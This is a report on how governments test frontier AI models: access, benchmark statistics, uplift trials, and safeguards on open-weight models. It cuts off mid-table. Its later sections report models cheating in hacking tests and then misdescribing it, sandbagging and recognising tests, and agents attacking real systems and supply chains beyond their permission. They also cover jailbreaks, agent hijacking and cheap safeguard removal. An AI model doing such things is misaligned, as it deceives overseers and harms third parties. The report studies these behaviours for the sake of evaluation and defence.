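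After that, the developer can release the model. The agencies can advise the developer to wait, but the order creates no power to stop the release. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

Two cases from the weeks after the signing show how much pressure the government can still apply. It asked Anthropic to pause the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic did not. Another company then claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department put both models under export controls on 12 June, which barred access for anyone abroad and for foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all its customers, and the shutdown lasted 19 days. The department's power to impose export controls is separate from the voluntary review. CAISI seems to have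 tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that its results influenced the decision.

Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the government's first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and customers needed government clearance to use the model, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The limits ended about two weeks later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company needed no permission. That was legally correct, although customers had still needed the government's clearance while the limits were in place.

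Officials finished the framework around the start of August, after both cases, so the cases show why a company might reluctantly join a voluntary review, but not how the completed procedure works. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that the government can also apply pressure through its contracts and research funding.

Little is known about how the review has worked since then, because the administration has kept the framework secret. It also declined to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that OpenAI submitted its Astra model and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". The NSA's deputy director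 would not say which companies take part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

### Hosting an open-weight model

The framework excludes open-weight models, so a government body usually gets such a model on the same day as everyone else. It then has to run the model itself, pay someone else to do so, or use the developer's online service. The last option would give the developer the test questions, and an American security agency often does not want a Chinese company to have them.

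In February 2026 NIST published a notice asking which companies could host open-weight models for CAISI. Hansen reported for the trade site MeriTalk that the agency wanted suppliers that could set up newly released models quickly, handle sudden increases in use and stay reliable. They also had to run the models accurately and show that they had done so. A badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should, and a tester may mistake the fault for a lack of ability. NIST also did not want suppliers to keep the data that passed through the models, which would include CAISI's private test questions.

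The notice was market research and did not commit NIST to buying anything. Replies were due by 10 March, and a contract was possible by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI ran the weights on its own cloud servers and completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. NIST published the findings in *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, 31 days after the model's release.

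Twenty-two days is quick for a set of tests covering general ability, hacking, biology and resistance to attack, and it is shorter than the 30 days that a developer may offer under the executive order. But for a closed model, those 30 days come before even the trusted partners have it, whereas anyone could use GLM-5.2 throughout CAISI's assessment. Better hosting would shorten only part of the delay, since CAISI would still have to run the tests, check the results and write them up. CAISI could remove the delay only by getting a copy before release, which again requires the developer's consent.

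Once a model's weights are public, testers have some advantages they lack with a closed model. CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai, and the company could not choose which version CAISI saw. If someone later questions a score, CAISI can run exactly the same model again.

### How access fails

Testers often have little time. The 30 days in the executive order are a maximum, and a developer may offer less. De Mooy notes that the order leaves open when the period starts, what would justify an extension and what happens when it ends. She proposes letting the developer release the model at the end of the period unless the government invokes a specific legal power. That would protect companies from an open-ended wait, but a slow or understaffed tester would lose its chance to finish before release. Automated tests can fit into a few weeks, but uplift studies are much harder to fit in because the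 tester has to recruit participants and give them time to work.

Asking for the model earlier creates a different problem, because the tested version may be unlike the product people eventually use. AISI had a pre-release snapshot when it studied Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment. Officials have encouraged companies in the American review to submit versions as close to release as possible, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to act on them. Developers also wanted to continue A/B testing, which compares variants of a model, during the government's review, and the White House reportedly agreed. A careful evaluator should therefore record exactly which version it tested and repeat at least some tests after release.

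A company can also decline to provide access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, although American bodies had received it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

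The White House's request that companies withhold new models from AISI became public later that month, and it showed that a developer's goodwill may not be enough to give the institute access. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to review the models and secure its own systems before partners received them. That is understandable, but British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and delaying Britain's testing does nothing to protect them.

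Private evaluators are in no stronger position, since the Associated Press found that AI companies can limit their access or do without them. In his letter, de Zoete stressed the access AISI still had, including to GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before release. He wrote that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This access is enough to follow AI's general progress, but it gives the British government no independent evidence about a model that a company withholds.

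## Designing and running a capability test

A tester with access to a model must still choose the tasks, decide how much help and computing power the model gets, and work out what the score means. NIST's main guide to this work is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. NIST published a first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It wrote the guide mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems.

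At the start of December 2026, the draft seemed to be the only version. NIST's news pages listed no final one, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cited the draft. The network built on NIST's work and added advice for outside evaluators, especially on elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give.

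NIST divides a test into three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

### Choosing an objective and a benchmark

Before running a test, a tester should write down what ability it wants to measure and how it will use the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes this as one of the draft's central recommendations. Suppose a government chemist wants to know whether a new model could help people with advanced chemistry. She can measure whether it answers graduate-level chemistry questions correctly without looking anything up, while "good at chemistry" is too vague to test. The specific definition also limits what she can later claim. A high score would show that the model knows a lot of chemistry, but not that a beginner could use its answers in a laboratory.

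She then has to find a benchmark that measures this ability. The International Network advises evaluators to read some of the questions themselves, because a benchmark's description may be inaccurate. A question may also test two abilities at once. For example, a model that knows the chemistry could still get a question wrong by misreading its diagram. A benchmark is "saturated" when all the leading models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. Human scores on the same questions help readers interpret a result, since 10% may be impressive on a test that most experts fail completely.

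According to Smith, NIST considers benchmarks most useful for tasks that are structured, stable over time and easy to verify, and less useful for subjective tasks or those that involve people. AISI's hacking tests are well suited to automation because the model either finds a hidden string of letters and numbers or does not. It would be much harder to write software that judges whether a model gave good advice about a failed experiment.

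The International Network warns that evaluators who automate scoring may come to favour tests that software can score easily. This is a danger for governments because some of the abilities that worry them most, such as helping someone recover when a plan goes wrong, are hard to test with questions that have a right answer.

### Running the test

The tester next writes a protocol, which sets out how to present the tasks to the model, what tools the model may use and how to score its answers. The scoring should be the same for every model, but the prompts can differ, because a format that works well for one model may work badly for another. If the aim is to find the most each model can do, the tester can adapt the prompts to each one. The tester should then put similar effort into every model, or the comparison will partly measure differences in that effort.

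If a tester tries 30 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate parts: two to five questions for informal experiments, 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The tester should not look at the last part until they have finished all the adjustments.

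This protects against luck but leaves few questions for the final score. With a 100-question benchmark, the final score would be based on only 20 to 30 questions, and chance could easily move it by eight points. The network accepts that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. A tester with a small benchmark would often do better to adjust the prompts on a different set of similar questions.

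The number of attempts can also change a result. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in five. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model has an 89% chance of passing (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Scores of 20% and 89% could therefore describe the same ability. The 89% figure is relevant when an attacker can keep trying until something works, and the 20% figure is relevant when a hospital needs the right answer every time.

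Many written answers have no single correct form, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. The judge needs a detailed marking scheme, and people should mark a sample of the same answers to check the judge's marks. AISI has published a statistical method for assessing such judges.

The International Network also recommends starting with small trial runs and comparing the results with scores that developers or others have published. A large difference may mean that the company hosting the model has compressed it or set it up badly. The comparison is a sensible way to find faults, but evaluators should not keep adjusting a test until it matches the developer's figure, because the test would no longer be an independent check.

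Testers should keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs, the model version, the host and all the settings. They can also agree on the experiments, and even draft the report, before they get the model. This saves time when a developer offers only a few weeks of access, and makes it harder for testers to run many experiments and publish only the striking ones.

### What 80 out of 100 means

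Suppose the chemist's benchmark has 100 questions and the model gets 80 right. A separate NIST report from February 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), distinguishes two things this score could measure. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

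If the chemist cares only about these 100 questions, and the model always gives the same answers, its accuracy is exactly 80%. Another model that gets 84 right is better on this benchmark. But she probably wants to know how the models would do on other chemistry questions. In that case, the 100 questions are a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score.

The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. It equals the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of the number of questions. When every answer is either right or wrong and a share *p* are right, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). With 80% of 100 questions right, the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and the standard error is 0.4/√100 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction,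 so here it runs from roughly 72% to 88%.

The rival's score of 84% is well inside this range and has its own standard error of about 3.7 points. If the two models had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √(4.0² + 3.7²), or about 5.4 points, which is larger than the gap.

Comparing the models question by question is more precise, because neither can then benefit from an easier sample. But the evidence would still be weak even in the rival's best case, where it gets the same 80 questions right plus four more. If two equally good models disagreed on four questions, one of them would be right on all four about one time in eight. With separate samples, a tester would need about 1,400 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of four points.

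Asking each question several times helps, but only up to a point. If half of the variance in the chemist's results came from differences in question difficulty and half from the model answering the same question differently each time, ten runs of every question would reduce the standard error for the wider population of questions from 4 points to about 3. More runs could not bring it below 2.8, because the test would still contain only 100 questions. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, ten runs would reduce the standard error from 2.8 points to 0.9.

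NIST found that the usual formula gives confidence intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it accounts for variation in the choice of questions even though the questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a tester should state which it is reporting.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are a fair sample of everything users might ask. Benchmark writers rarely choose questions at random from that range, and the standard error does not correct for a set that is too narrow.

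### What a mixed model adds

AI 800-3 also demonstrates a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version gives every AI model an ability and every question a difficulty:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is higher by 1. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the answers, much as item response theory does for school exams.

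A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) can often measure an AI model's performance more precisely by accounting for the difficulty of each question. NIST tried the method on results from 22 leading models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simpler methods but with narrower confidence intervals.

The method can also reveal problems with the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to which questions were difficult for the 22 models. The questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models, or the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, selecting the questions labeled "hard" would not reliably make the test harder for models.

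A GLMM can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. One group had word problems about simple tables, and the other asked whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. This could matter to users because they can learn when to trust a model that reliably solves certain questions and reliably fails others. That is much harder if the model sometimes gets the same question right and sometimes wrong.

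Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is also about reliability. In it, researchers gave NIST their findings on AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions.

The extra precision of a GLMM depends on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across questions. Evaluators can check some of these against the data. If the assumptions are badly wrong, the narrow intervals will be misleading. In 2025, AISI published a related method called HiBayES, designed partly for expensive tests that may produce fewer than 20 results each. With so few results, the assumptions affect the answer more, so it is especially important to state them.

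NIST wants evaluators to include confidence intervals or standard errors in the final report and to avoid claiming more than the benchmark supports. The chemist could fairly write that the model, without internet access, answered 80% of 100 graduate-level questions correctly, with a margin of error of about eight points. That result would not justify saying that the model has the skills of a professional chemist.

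### Testing how much a model helps people

NIST's newest guide, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, explains how to measure uplift, the difference a model's help makes to people's performance. NIST published the first draft on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so the advice could still change considerably.

The most convincing design is a randomised controlled trial, like those used to test medicines. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group gets the model, while the control group does the same task without it, with the same amount of time. If people chose their own group, those already skilled with AI might choose the model, and the researchers could mistake their skill for the model's effect.

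The control group usually keeps the tools that people already have, such as internet search. If its members had nothing, the study would measure the value of having any source of information. But ordinary search engines now include AI answers, so researchers have to decide whether to allow these. Banning them would show how much AI adds in total. Allowing them would show how much the new model adds to what people can already use, which is usually what a government needs to know when deciding what to do about the model.

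Researchers should also choose the outcome they will measure in advance. They might ask independent experts to judge whether each person produced a workable laboratory plan, without telling the experts which group the person was in. For dangerous subjects, researchers can use a harmless task that needs similar skills, but they then have to argue that the results carry over to the dangerous task.

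If 15 of the 50 people in the control group succeed and 25 of the 50 people with the model do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. But the standard error of this difference is almost 10 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 39. A study of 100 people could therefore leave a government unsure whether the model makes hardly any difference or more than doubles the success rate.

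Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found methodological problems at every stage. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and test systems that record the version of everything used. Version records are particularly useful because a company may update its model during a trial. Published studies also often leave out important details for safety reasons, so other researchers struggle to judge or repeat them.

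Benchmarks are quicker but give only indirect evidence of uplift. In autumn 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which generally got about half the questions right, while the best reached about 67%. A researcher at Scale described the project as a study of how much uplift a novice can get. The questions measure whether a model gives answers and how accurate they are, but not whether a novice would understand an answer, notice a mistake in it or manage to carry it out.

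### How a score can mislead

Several common faults can make a score wrong even when the statistics are right. The table shows how testers can recognise them.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power | Too low | The score is still rising when the budget runs out |
| Training on the test questions | Too high | The model does much worse on new questions of the same kind |
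| Cheating | Too high | Records show that the model took a forbidden shortcut |
| Recognising the test | Too high or too low | The model mentions being tested, or changes its behaviour when clues are removed |

#### Too small a computing budget

An AI agent can work on a task for hours, trying one approach after another. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) it may use. If the limit is too low, the agent may fail a task that it would have solved with more tokens.

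AISI studied this with the security company Irregular and found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in hacking tasks. It later showed that raising the limits changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. The effect on apparent progress is especially important for policy because, if newer models make better use of long runs, a fixed limit could hide much of their improvement.

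The best remedy is to test at several budgets and report all the results. If the score stops rising as the budget grows, the tester can be more confident of having found the model's limit under that setup. Testing at several budgets can be expensive, so AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are already precise.

A realistic test budget depends on whose use of the model the test is meant to represent. Smith reports that NIST's draft treats cost control as a principle of test design, partly because more reasoning can raise a model's score. A tester should spend heavily to find out what a well-funded attacker could achieve, but a small business choosing a model needs to know how well it performs at a price the business can afford.

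#### Training on the test questions

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published benchmarks and their answers. A model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Training on many questions in the same style can also raise a model's score without making it much better at the underlying task.

Evaluators can write new questions of similar difficulty and see whether the score falls, or use a held-out benchmark from the start. NIST is doing this on a larger scale through its AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the programme is open to organisations and individuals. Experts can submit original data and tasks from their own field and learn how leading models perform on them. Developers can submit models and see how they compare with others on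 the growing collection, which NIST keeps out of training.

The programme began by testing models that handle both images and text on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It should make comparisons in those fields more trustworthy, but it does not replace CAISI's tests for dangerous abilities. Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the benchmark, so participants have to trust NIST and the experts who supplied the data.

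#### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as using a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach a goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI examined its hacking tests, which allow models to attack only certain systems, and found that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, although AISI had not prompted any of them to do so.

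AISI used another language model to search test records for cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had already found. The monitor can still miss cases, so the cheating rates are minimum estimates. Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not targets, and probing the test software for the answer.

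More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the differences in cheating rates depend largely on how each developer trained its model, which suggests that developers may be able to reduce cheating without making their models less capable. But a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to notice, so the same rate of cheating could do more damage.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they did not consistently admit them, and less than half the time they described them as wrong. Some said that the action had been allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding. Reading the model's written reasoning was not enough either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. Some considered in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

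Unnoticed cheating can inflate a score. If a model appears to solve 60 of 100 tasks but used forbidden shortcuts in six of those 60, it legitimately solved only 54. Its true ability may be a little higher, because it might have solved some of the other six honestly. To find out, the tester can block the shortcuts and repeat those tasks.

AISI says that its staff review the records for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. The qualification is needed because nobody can count the cases that both the staff and the software missed. The reviews also take time, which is a serious drawback when evaluators have only a few weeks of access before a model's release. In at least one case, review was not enough to make a result reliable. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's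 GPT-5.6 Sol by the private evaluator METR.

The International Network recommends removing internet access unless the task needs it, isolating the test environment, and searching the records with software that people have checked. However, its guide does not fully cover tests of agents, which give a model the most opportunities to cheat.

#### Recognising the test

A model may behave differently if it detects a test. It might follow rules more carefully than usual, or it might deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A capability test that misses sandbagging can make a dangerous model look harmless.

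Hiding the test from an agent is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Sometimes a model's output states that it appears to be in a test. The International Network asks evaluators to report this and discuss how it might have affected the result. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure this. Testers can make the environment more realistic, or run the same task with and without obvious clues that it is a test. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in an exercise where some researchers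 tried to identify sandbagging models that others had prepared. For now, a low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability, because a model can hide an ability but cannot easily fake one without cheating.

### The incident at AISI

A hacking test can also harm people outside it. AISI's July study describes a test that was accidentally impossible to solve. The model kept looking for another way to succeed and used a service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage or leaked information, but acknowledged that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

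Later in 2026, AISI disclosed a more serious incident, in which agents in a routine hacking evaluation took unapproved action against real people and organisations. AISI's incident report described its findings, their implications and the steps it was taking in response.

On 28 September, AISI published results from simulations that tested whether models would carry out an unapproved supply-chain attack (an attack on software or services that other organisations depend on). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so more often than the company's earlier models. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its test environment and the work that remained. On 23 October, it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack in the incident, with wider lessons about how models behave and how people should oversee them.

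AISI deserves credit for publishing the incident, because it depends on developers' trust and so had a reason to keep quiet. It already knew about the general danger. In March it had released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of an isolated environment, and in July it described using advanced models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. This work was not enough to prevent harm, which suggests that evaluators with less money and fewer engineers should be very cautious about running similar tests.

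The incident also makes it harder to decide how realistic a test should be. Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could help them do. NIST already considered whether to allow internet access an important decision, because models can use it to look up the answers. Evaluators now have a much stronger reason to use a simulated internet wherever they can, even if it makes the results somewhat less realistic.

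American agencies have since issued guidance for such cases. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They advise operators to watch for unexpected activity, shut down the behaviour, notify the government, and confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work. The guidance is for developers of advanced models, but government testers run the same kinds of agents and need the same precautions.

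## Testing safeguards on models that anyone can modify

A safeguard test is useful only if the safeguards it measures are still in place when somebody tries to misuse the model. A closed model's safeguards usually are, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights, mainly refusals, and users can remove these too.

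AISI wrote in August 2025 that people could undo existing tamper-resistant training methods in minutes, using a few dozen training examples. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said her team had found removing safeguards from capable open-weight models "pretty trivial and low-cost". She also pointed out that getting information from a model is a small part of a biological attack. The attacker would still need to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent.

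A refusal rate for an open-weight model applies only to people who use the model without modifying it. That covers most users, including some malicious ones, but probably not the determined and competent attackers that governments worry about most.

### CAISI's results for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models. CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models in tests with public jailbreaks on subjects such as phishing and malware. OpenAI had released one of the American models, gpt-oss,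 with open weights, so the gap probably depends more on how much effort each developer put into refusals than on whether it published the weights.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This finding applies to downloaded models better than the jailbreak figures do, because the user of a hijacked agent is the victim and has no reason to remove its defences.

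CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build a working attack, even in tasks that allowed up to 300 messages. For the malicious requests, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. The jailbreak used on GLM-5.2 tended to make its answers less detailed. Attackers can easily leave out their malicious purpose, and CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with hacking when a request isn't openly malicious.

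In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models, but more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The American models had their developers' filters on and GLM-5.2 had none, so the comparison shows what users encounter, but not how much of the difference is due to the filters rather than trained refusals.

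GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the model resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

The main limitation of CAISI's safeguard tests is that they used only prompts, so CAISI calls the results a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model. It did not test any version of the model with its refusals removed. NIST adds in its summary of the assessment that users who run the model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust these looked in the tests.

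Other evidence suggests that even the results for prompting may be too favourable. A consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. Thirty known jailbreaks are a reasonable sample, but an attacker needs only one that works. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI reported an extreme case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request testers made directly, yet low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time. When CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

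### AISI's review of the options

AISI's August 2025 review covers protections built into a model, tools released alongside it, and procedures developers can follow before and after release. The table lists the methods most relevant to testing.

| Method | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data curation | Keep the model from learning dangerous material | Filters make mistakes and can reduce the quality of the data |
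| Tamper-resistant training | Suppress harmful abilities in a way that is hard to reverse | Current versions are easy to reverse |
| Model provenance | Trace copies and altered versions of a model | Users can evade it with some effort |
| Filters released with the model | Screen requests and answers | Users can switch them off |
| Full-access audit | Find the worst that a modified model could do | It measures the risk but does not reduce it |

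AISI's researchers rated the methods by their best guess. They considered data curation one of the two most important, because it reduces the risk of a release. The other was the full-access audit, in which testers can change the model as an attacker would. AISI said that testing a model after adversarial further training is a crucial step for open-weight releases. By that standard, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was incomplete, even though CAISI had the necessary access, with the weights on its own servers.

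Filters that users can switch off still prevent accidents, hinder unsophisticated users and give other companies a safeguard to build into their products.

The review also lists unsolved problems. Researchers do not know exactly how the contents of training data lead to harmful abilities, or why some models have almost no knowledge of a subject while others have the knowledge but do not reveal it in their answers. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had reported work on filtering their data, but had not published enough for outsiders to judge how well it worked.

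### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusals leave a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker who removes them can use that knowledge. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to teach it to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives. The study was a collaboration between AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group.

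The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Their software first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which were about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The stricter of two filters removed every flagged document. The weaker one did the same in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage a second program checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

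To measure the effect, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868 questions.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well, and filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then trained the models further on roughly 24,000 documents about biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added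 after training. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers trained a model on ordinary encyclopedia text, so a company that customises such a model for innocent reasons could disable the safeguard without knowing it.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers gave them a relevant scientific abstract, they answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers note that a person who can look the information up gains less from a model that repeats it. Filtering also seems poorly suited to harms that require no special knowledge, such as abusive writing. The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology, but this failed and often raised their scores on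 the dangerous questions.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, and a later AISI study estimated that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to obtain, since the documents and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to create. If they are right, a filtered model is protected mostly by the difficulty of assembling the missing data, so the protection will be weak in any field where that data is public.

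The models were also small and did not match other open models of their size. The study is good evidence that filtering works better than the alternatives, but weaker evidence about how a leading model would respond to the same attack.

### Filtering in protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests filtering in a field where most of the data is public. A protein language model learns from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text, and scientists use it for tasks such as predicting the effect of a mutation. Developers usually release these models with open weights. Because the models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus, some developers leave viral data out of the training set.

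The researchers, from AISI, Oxford and other institutions, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving them and left performance on other proteins largely unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models. The unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations between the smallest size and the largest. The filtered models made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones, although the second figure has a wide uncertainty range (13% to 60%).

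The average hides large differences between viruses. Retroviruses accounted for over three-quarters of the largest filtered model's loss on one task, while there was almost no loss in predicting mutations for some other families. A developer could therefore truthfully report that filtering reduced a model's ability with viruses even if it made little difference for the virus that matters most.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. This cost less than $80 in computing time, even in the most expensive case. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. AISI described filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The study covered only one family of models, with a single training run for each version, and it measured skill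 with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments and developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. They see some promise in controlling data, because the models mostly had to be trained on a family of viruses to perform well on it. But Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025) report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that less than an hour of further training on one chip restored an ability that filtering had removed from Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. The model regained it by generalising from related viruses. The findings are compatible if models generalise between close relatives but not between distant families. In that case, data controls would also have to cover a dangerous virus's relatives.

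### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

A developer can also keep a biological tool's weights private and let only approved people use it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on each tool's risk, with checks on who the users are and whether they have a legitimate purpose. Restricting access works only if an outsider cannot easily build an equivalent tool.

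*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild scientific AI tools from their training data and published descriptions. Researchers at AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, chose three tools: a closed one for designing molecules, which they did not name, and two public ones for designing proteins, ProteinMPNN and the much more complex RFdiffusion3. They gave each agent the training data, 12 hours on a modest graphics chip, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The agents had no internet access. Each agent made three attempts under each condition, and the researchers scored the results against the original tool on one measure of performance.

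| Tool | Best agent's average score with the full paper (original = 100%) | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
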